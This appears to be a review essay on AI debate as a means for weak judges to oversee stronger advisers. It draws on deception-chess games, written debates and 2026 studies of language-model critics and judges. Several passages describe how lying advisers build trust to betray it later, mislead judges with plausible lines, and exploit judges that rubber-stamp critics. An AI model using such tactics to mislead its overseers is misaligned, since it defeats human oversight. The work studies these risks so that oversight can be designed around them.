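| Program | Komodo 12, about 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Time used, out of 3 hours | about 2.5 hours | just over 2 hours |
| Result | the player won | the player lost |

The ratings for game 1 are rough estimates on the US Chess Federation's scale, while those for game 2 come from Chess.com, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Given the game 1 ratings, the player alone would score about 9% against the program, and one of the advisers about 85%.

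The liars in game 1 began with good advice because early sabotage would have exposed them. The player, who had the white pieces, made no big mistake until move 17, when one liar suggested pushing a pawn to d6. The honest adviser looked at two replies, liked White's position after both, and missed the reply that Black played.

On move 21, the honest adviser recommended moving the queen to d5. One of the two liars privately agreed it was the best move, and so tried to talk the player out of it. The liar said that the queen might get trapped on d5 and that the recommendation was probably a plot to help Black. The player chose a quieter queen move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the liar had accidentally saved the player from a blunder that might have lost the game.

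On move 30, with White two pawns ahead, the honest adviser suggested pushing a pawn to f7. Black could take the pawn, but White could then trade the queens and rooks and still be a pawn ahead in a simple endgame. Everyone was suspicious of a move that gave up a pawn, and the player moved the queen instead. A move later White pushed the same pawn, which won Black's queen for a rook.

One liar gave up near the end and admitted lying, but the player still thought the other liar was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. The player reported judging the moves rather than testing the advisers. This meant avoiding positions that looked risky, however strongly the advisers recommended them, and giving a lot of weight to moves that all three supported, which is sensible because the honest adviser supported those moves too. The player also found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think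 of good ones.

The liar whom the player trusted had planned to build trust and betray it later, but the program collapsed first. It had given away one and a half pawns in the opening and played badly again after move 25. The liar thought another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough to sabotage the game.

In game 2 the beginner played Black and had trouble with chess notation, once playing a different pawn move from the one the advisers had suggested. On move 17 the honest adviser strongly recommended trading queens, but the beginner followed the lying advisers and moved a knight.

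The decisive mistake came on move 22. White's queen was attacking Black's queen, and Black's knight could capture a rook on a1. One liar suggested taking the rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short, and the player took the rook at once. White captured the queen on the next move and gave checkmate on move 34. A beginner could have spotted the queen capture, which was only one ply deep, but the player didn't stop to check. Black could have traded queens first and then taken the rook.

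Most disagreements in game 2 had no such short answer. The player couldn't follow lines of more than one or two moves, so the advisers argued mainly from general strategic ideas. This made it harder for the honest adviser to show which advice was better, because a liar can also find a respectable principle to support a bad move.

Afterwards the player said they had been sure that the adviser who suggested taking the rook was lying. They had not realised there was a second liar, but once told, they correctly identified them with 90% confidence. The player in game 1 won while trusting a liar, whereas the player in game 2 lost after following the advice of someone they suspected of lying. Recognising the liar and choosing the right move are separate skills, and a player under time pressure can spot the liar and still choose the wrong move.

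One win and one loss are consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The player, advisers and program also differed between the two games, and neither player played a comparison game without advice. These games therefore don't show that a wider skill gap makes lying easier, although the organiser reasonably worried that it might.

### A liar under questioning

Written debates remove the time pressure and let the judge question each adviser. Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, invited readers of an online forum to try two such debates, in which he played both the honest and lying "AIs". He wrote all the arguments for the first debate in advance. Black could move the queen to c5, which the honest adviser recommended, or capture White's queen on b5.

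At least five readers gave an opinion. Three preferred the capture, including one with a US rating of 2100, and two leaned towards the better move. One of those two had guessed that the capture was the natural human choice and that Willis had found the other move with an engine, which had nothing to do with the arguments. The result is weak evidence about deception because both moves leave Black better off. Willis admitted that the difference between them was too small and the lines too complicated.

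In the second debate, readers could ask the advisers questions before choosing a move for White, but the advisers would not respond to each other. The honest adviser recommended h3, a pawn move that protected another pawn on g4. The liar recommended h4, which prepared an attack.

One reader, with an estimated rating of about 1450 on Chess.com, questioned both advisers at length. The reader asked the liar what would happen if Black answered h4 with a knight move, whether White's king would be too exposed, and how Black could equalise against h3. The reader then set a trap, telling both advisers that neither was trustworthy and asking them to choose quickly between two other moves. Both answered honestly that one of these moves would lead to an equal position, so the trap did not expose the liar.

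The reader ended up 75% confident in the liar and chose h4. An engine evaluated h4 at about −200 centipawns and h3 at about +200. The Lichess curve converts these to expected scores for White of 32% and 68%.

The refutation of h4 was to capture the pawn on g4. The liar had mentioned this capture in the opening statement, with a line in which White wins a rook for a bishop or knight. The material count was correct, but Black stands better at the end of the line. The reader accepted the line and never asked the honest adviser about it. Even after checking with an engine and looking 12 plies ahead, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning.

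The honest adviser had given a strong hint when answering the trap question. It described almost the same sequence of captures after a different White move, and added that Black would be slightly better because the position was blocked and White's rooks would have little to do. The reader didn't connect this with h4. Willis thought asking the honest adviser about the capture would have exposed the disagreement, though the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe.

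The case for debate assumes that an honest debater can attack a lie as soon as it appears. Here the honest adviser had to wait for a question, so the reader had to find the weak point alone, a task that debate is meant to spare a weak judge. If the honest adviser had been allowed to reply to the opening statement, the capture would probably have become the main subject of the debate. The test also had only one reader and one position, and because Willis wrote both sides, the two advisers could not be questioned independently. Willis recognised that separate advisers might have reacted differently to the trap.

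### How suspicion affects honest advice

The honest adviser's pawn push in *Deception Chess* ran into the problem that Miller and colleagues had described. A simple calculation shows that the player's distrust was reasonable. With one honest adviser among three, each has a one-in-three chance of being the honest one. Suppose an honest adviser recommends an odd-looking sacrifice on 5% of moves and a liar does so on 10%. When an adviser recommends one, the chance that this adviser is honest falls from 33% to

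(1/3 × 0.05) / (1/3 × 0.05 + 2/3 × 0.10) = 20%

The player would be right to become more suspicious, even if every sacrifice honest advisers recommended was correct. An honest adviser who understands this will keep some of the best moves to themselves. In *Deception Chess*, the honest adviser wondered afterwards whether it would have been better to hold back suspicious-looking moves such as f7, but also thought that helping someone by being less than honest was very risky. One reader proposed that the adviser instead name the best move, admit that it looks suspicious, and recommend a safer one.

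Ordinary mistakes can also look like lies. In Willis's first debate, the reader who later chose h4 began by trusting the honest adviser. The reader had found a strong bishop move for Black and became suspicious when the adviser's analysis left it out. An engine later confirmed that the bishop move was best. The adviser's line was also too long for the reader to check. After struggling with it, the reader had lost most of their trust in the honest adviser and was too tired to examine the liar's argument as closely.

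Firmness is no better a sign of honesty. One of the liars in game 1 kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. The liar felt unable to back down, since an honest adviser would not change their mind just because two probable liars disagreed.

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes a chess experiment with teams of language models. A warning about possible liars cut the median result from +198 to +46.5 centipawns, even though no liar was present.

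### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Outside chess, researchers have run debates on a much larger scale. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. A strong language model wrote a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. The two could then reply to each other, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They mainly compared debate with "consultancy", in which the first model defends its solution without a critic.

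They scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never identifies an incorrect one.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same three researchers added mathematics problems. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores in all eight tests. In the "one critique" column, the judge saw the solution and the critic's first message, with no further replies.

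| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
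| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as helped by debate: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pair on code and maths, and gpt-oss on maths. Debate compares well partly because scores were low under consultancy, where one model defends its solution unopposed. In maths, all three judges did worse with this one-sided defence than when they saw the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but about as well with no arguments as with debate.

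The improvement on the first three rows is much clearer, since debate also beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points. Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. With a critic, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. For code, the researchers also tried two independent defenders instead of one, but this did not close the gap, so more advocacy from the same side could not replace a critic's objections.

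The first critique brought nearly all the benefit, and later replies made little difference. A critic of a computer program can show that the program is faulty in one message, by giving an input on which it fails. A chess adviser can also settle the matter in one message if the opponent will take the queen next move, but in chess the evidence is often in the later replies. In the Elephant Trap, the honest side has to keep answering until Black wins the queen back.

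One commenter doubted that this counted as debate, because nobody told the critics to lie and they were free to agree with the solution. The commenter thought the set-up was closer to an elaborate grading system. The researchers accepted that it was not adversarial and planned to test a zero-sum version. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. The five improvements were smaller on ordinary accuracy, ranging from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

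These experiments therefore show what a weak judge can gain from a capable critic who is trying to be right, but not what happens when the critic wants the judge to be wrong. No debater in them had a reason to build an obfuscated argument.

### Checking the critique or taking it on trust

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treats its critique as a claim to check. Neither condition held in the two code pairings where debate failed.

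To see whether judges checked anything themselves, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the three most successful pairings on logic and code, the judges did some of their own checking in 91% to 100% of these cases when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time under consultancy, but only 31% in a full debate and 16% after a single critique. It tended to summarise what the critic had written and then decide. An objection can evidently make a weak judge check less, because it can repeat someone else's opinion.

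Other results suggest that even the judges that checked relied heavily on the critic. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss the figures were 90.3% and 56.4%. Elasky and colleagues thought much of the judges' behaviour was probably "just rubber stamping", although they had prompted the judges to check for themselves.

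The two findings are compatible. The transcript review covered only correct verdicts, so it missed any case in which a judge checked superficially and then endorsed a mistaken critique. The drop in recall may also be due to the difficulty of the problems rather than the mistaken critiques, since critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which are hard for judges too. The judge and critic came from the same family of models, so they may have shared blind spots, as two copies of a chess engine do.

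The overall score hides this dependence. Suppose a critic is right 90% of the time and the judge performs like the larger Qwen model. The judge then gets about 83% of cases right overall, which looks like good supervision, but does worse than chance when the critic is wrong. An adversary who could choose when the critic is wrong could exploit this weakness.

### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over little-known facts about science and technology, with one assigned to defend the true statement and the other the false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment.

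The researchers chose topics on which people often hold a mistaken general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the people in each version started with the right general belief and the rest with the wrong one. The table shows the results for people and for some of the language models, which were not told what to believe in these tests.

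| Judge | What the judge saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | one-sided argument | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the large fall for Gemma, a small open model that ended up close to guessing. The changes for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

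The comparison between people and models needs care because they started at different levels of accuracy. Most of the models already answered most questions correctly, so their accuracy could fall much further than it could rise, while the people started below 50%. The people who read a debate also happened to start ten points lower than those who heard one side. After the arguments, the two groups were only nine points apart, and with fewer than a hundred people in each, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The evidence that debate improved people's own answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat a one-sided argument.

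The researchers also gave some models a mistaken general belief at the start, which lowered their accuracy and left more room for correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 3.5% before the debate to 20.2% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A debate can thus entrench a weak judge's error, and it is hard to predict which models this will happen to.

Discussion among judges did not reliably help either. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in starting with the right belief abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in starting with the wrong belief switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. The panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when Carro and colleagues required them to reach a consensus. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models became more accurate after discussion, rising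 from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Human judges did best when the researchers combined their votes after the debate. Giving more weight to confident voters raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confident individuals were also right more often. In a pooled sample, 74.0% of people who were at least 75% confident were right after the debate, compared with 61.3% of everyone. About one in four of the confident people was still wrong, and the reader who chose h4 was also 75% confident.

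## How far does chess stand in for questions with no game to finish?

The experimenters in all these debates knew the right answer. People would need debate most on questions whose answers nobody knows, but a judge of those questions lacks several advantages that chess offers.

### What makes chess easy to check

The rules of chess are fixed and complete, so a beginner can check a debater's claim that Black's knight can take on d5. Computer-checked mathematics has the same advantage, and programming mostly does too. In a debate about whether a drug is safe, the two sides can also argue about what "safe" means, how rare a side effect has to be to be acceptable, and which studies count.

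A chess game also has an end that anyone can score. Miller and colleagues describe a simpler task that shows why this matters. A player chooses the inputs of a mathematical function, with advice from a system that may be hostile, and receives the output as a payoff. If the player can easily calculate the output, a hostile adviser can only waste a little time. If the player can calculate it for some inputs but not others, a loyal adviser will probably stick to the inputs the player can check, even when another would be better. The hardest case is when the player can only estimate the output. A hostile adviser will then look for inputs that seem better than they are, so the player must allow for the adviser's motives as well as errors in the estimate. Players can only estimate the value of a quiet chess position until someone plays it out, and many questions about policy or research remain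 at this stage for years.

Two chess engines can play from the same position 120 times in an afternoon, but a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Clinical trials use many similar patients instead, which is slow and measures a treatment's average effect. Some decisions, such as whether to release a powerful AI system, may allow only one attempt.

Exact symmetries are also rare outside games. Two patients who differ only in age may need different drugs, so a model can recommend different drugs for them without being inconsistent. A few exact relations still hold. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and a choice between two options should not depend on which one is presented first.

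Every chess move leads to another chess position, so a challenger can use the same kind of judgment throughout a playout. But a claim that a new material would make better batteries breaks down into questions about chemistry, manufacturing and prices. A model that learned to recognise good batteries from test results might be poor at answering all three, and could then be in the same position as the honest debater facing an obfuscated argument.

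Finally, anyone can download an engine strong enough to challenge a claim about a chess position. In a field where one AI system is far ahead, the only capable challenger may be a copy of that system, which would miss the same errors.

Miller and colleagues suggest testing how widely the lessons of chess apply by changing the game. Researchers could add players, chance or hidden information, or make it possible for both sides to gain. They could also give the deceptive adviser a different goal, such as getting the opponent's queen captured, regardless of who wins. If the same ways of handling advisers worked in many games, people would have some reason to expect them to work with a powerful AI. If not, people could limit their use of such a system to the circumstances in which those methods had worked.

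### The objection that debaters can just play on

A commenter on the first game of *Deception Chess* doubted that chess was a good test, because debaters with plenty of time can more or less play out the game, with each objection as a move and each answer as a reply. If a judge reaches the right verdict this way, it shows only that playing out the game works, which is not evidence that arguments would work without it.

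The comments also include a possible fix, which is to debate a single move that weak players find unclear but strong players agree on. This would be faster than a whole game and give less noisy results for the time spent. About 200 verdicts would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. At ten minutes each, they would take about 33 hours, while each of the two games took over two hours to produce one result.

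With only a single move, the judge also cannot work out who is honest by seeing how earlier advice turned out. According to the comment defending this change, such hindsight is unrepresentative of the real problem but very valuable in practice. It was unclear whether debate could add anything to it.

Debating one move doesn't fully answer the objection, because the advisers can still argue from the moves that would follow. Suitable positions are also hard to find. When strong players agree on a move that puzzles weaker ones, the reason is often a tactic that a short line is enough to show. The position in Willis's second debate is closer to suitable, because the reader couldn't understand the refutation of h4 even with an engine's help.

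Willis saw no easy way to argue about such positions. In *AI debate*, he worried that exchanging lines of play would not settle the argument, because there are so many possible continuations, and that both sides could use general principles equally well.

### Whether confusion belongs in the test

After the second game, the organiser listed the beginner's trouble with notation and the shortage of time as reasons to be careful with the result. A commenter disagreed, arguing that both belong in the test because people who rely on AI advice about a hard problem will also be short of time and make elementary mistakes. Those mistakes could ruin the work even if every adviser were honest, so preventing them is part of the advisers' job.

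Another commenter replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, so the loss is weak evidence about deception. Nobody would assign a difficult programming task to someone who had never written code. The organiser added that people in the real case would know their goal but be unsure how to reach it. The first commenter answered that people today may understand the skills needed to align a superintelligent AI about as well as that person understands programming. Honest advisers would also probably have stopped the game to explain the notation. If fear of liars prevented this, the missing explanation should count as a harm of deception in the experiment.

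A comparison group with three honest advisers could satisfy both sides. If beginners won 60% of their games with honest advisers and 20% with one honest adviser and two liars, deception would account for the drop of 40 percentage points. Confusion and weak play would account for the 40% of games that beginners lost even with honest advisers.

### Tests with fewer of chess's advantages

The organiser never got beyond two games, so the designs below are still proposals. Each needs the same positions judged under three conditions: by the judge alone, with one adviser, and with a debate.

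Under a cap on plies, the advisers could not discuss any position more than, say, four plies from the disputed one. The cap has to cover the whole debate, or the advisers could play out the game four plies at a time. One reader of Willis's debates reported that they could not spot hidden traps once a line reached three moves, so a cap of about four plies would keep every line short enough for a similar judge to check.

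The cap could also help a liar. In the Elephant Trap, it would cut off the refutation just before Black wins the queen back, and the honest adviser would have to convince the judge of the rest in words. If debate still beat a single adviser when the refutation lay beyond the cap, the judge would be learning something from the words that the moves did not show, which would count in favour of debate. If debate lost its advantage in those cases, it would have added little to calculation.

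The test would be even harder if nobody could play the position out until the judge had decided. The advisers would argue about quiet positions, where no short line settles the question, and the experimenters would then find the answer with a tablebase or a long engine match. If judges did better with the debate than with the engines' evaluations alone, that would be good evidence that people can debate an intuition. If not, it would be a reason not to rely on debate for questions that nobody can play out.

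Debates over a single undecided move are most useful when the better move looks odd. Debate would pass if judges chose such moves more often than they did alone or after a one-sided argument. It would fail if they kept choosing the natural-looking move, or became more confident without becoming more accurate. Some rounds should have only honest advisers, because a judge who suspects lies just as often in those rounds isn't detecting them. Land, a titled player who commented on the project, thought that against a reasonably strong opponent almost any human advice looks deceptive, even when nobody means to deceive.

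Another commenter proposed a test with no lying or arguing. A player gets help from two engines of different strength, without knowing which is stronger. In the first stage, the player sees only each engine's best moves and their scores. In the second, the player also sees lines up to a certain depth. In the last, the player can use the engines freely, and can even play them against each other, while the player's own clock runs.

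Suppose the player performs at a rating of 1500 with the weaker engine's help and 2100 with the stronger one's. If both engines are then unlabelled, a rating near 2100 would mean that the player can tell them apart. A player who guessed should end up around 1800, or nearer 1500 if single blunders decide most games. If the rating jumped only when the player could use the engines freely, the improvement would probably come from playouts, which would be a bad sign for debate on questions that can't be played out. A rise when the player first saw the engines' lines would be more encouraging. The experimenters could then add advisers who argue for each engine's moves, and see whether the rating was higher than at the same stage without debate.

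The commenter also estimated how little a single move reveals about an engine. If a game consists of 30 equally important moves, a rating gap counts for 1/√30 as much on one move as over the whole game. A 300-point advantage, which gives a score of about 85% in a full game, would look like a 55-point advantage, or 58%. But if a few blunders decide most games, a decisive move reveals nearly as much as the whole game, while most other moves reveal nothing. The proposer didn't plan to run the experiment and doubted that any result would change minds about AI risk.

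### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Like an engine's evaluation of a quiet position, this judgment has to be made before anyone knows the outcome.

*TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, tests whether AI models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident. A model is right if it chooses the proposal that researcher scored higher.

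Experts who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60%, and none of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing. Luck may explain part of Fable 5's lead, since the best of 19 guessers will often do well on 92 questions. But its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on each answer.

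Nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% measures agreement between experts rather than how often they are right. Baig and colleagues used preferences because much safety research concerns future AI systems and has no results to check yet. If most researchers shared a mistaken assumption, a model that rejected it would score lower, much as Crafty penalized Kasparov's best move.

Discussion alone did not increase agreement between experts in different pairs. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% after, both about what guessing would give. Among judgments made with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* noted that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, so more time might have helped.

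The reasons the researchers disagreed suggest what a debate could fix. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. An opponent could point out either problem in a sentence. In 23% they had different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment might settle some of these. In 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease, or combined them differently, and no experiment can show which weights are right.

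One of chess's exact symmetries has a counterpart in questions with no game to finish. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which is clearly an error whichever proposal is better.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores the results of research choices instead. The model under test designs an experiment, and a separate AI system writes the code, runs it and reports back. The cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and a program scores the final result on hidden data. The researchers gave eight AI research tasks to 20 models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. A model that takes 20 hours to reach the score the best human attempt reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude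 Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

TasteVal resembles a playout. Each choice of experiment leads to a new situation, until a program gives a score that everyone accepts. Nobody has to explain the experiments or approve of them. As in a chess game, the score depends on the whole series of choices, so later mistakes can spoil a good start. TASTE is more like asking strong players to vote on a position that nobody will play out.

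Opus 5 matched the best experts approximately on four of the TasteVal tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12, but its results on TASTE were indistinguishable from guessing. The tests differ in too many ways to show that the missing score explains the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this more directly by repeating those four tasks without telling the models how the program would score their work. Opus 5's multiplier fell to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts in the comparison had seen their scores. In almost every run, the models made their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 4.5 mostly took its tests from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the hidden score poorly.

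Replays are also much more expensive than in chess. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. Repeating one full run 120 times would take 4,800 hours of computing, or 200 days on one chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict an experiment's score before seeing the result, which is close to a static evaluation. Guessing that the score would be the same as last time produced, on average, nearly three times the error that random variation makes unavoidable. The best models have closed about half the gap between that guess's error and the unavoidable error. A judge could use a model's record of accuracy to decide how far to trust its predictions without hearing reasons for them, but only for experiments similar to those already run.

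TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one worth solving. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with papers that researchers in the same field later publish. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models fell well short of the human researchers. They were better at identifying the directions a field was taking than at turning those directions into concrete approaches. This method doesn't need a panel of experts, but it gives no credit for a good idea that the whole field overlooked.
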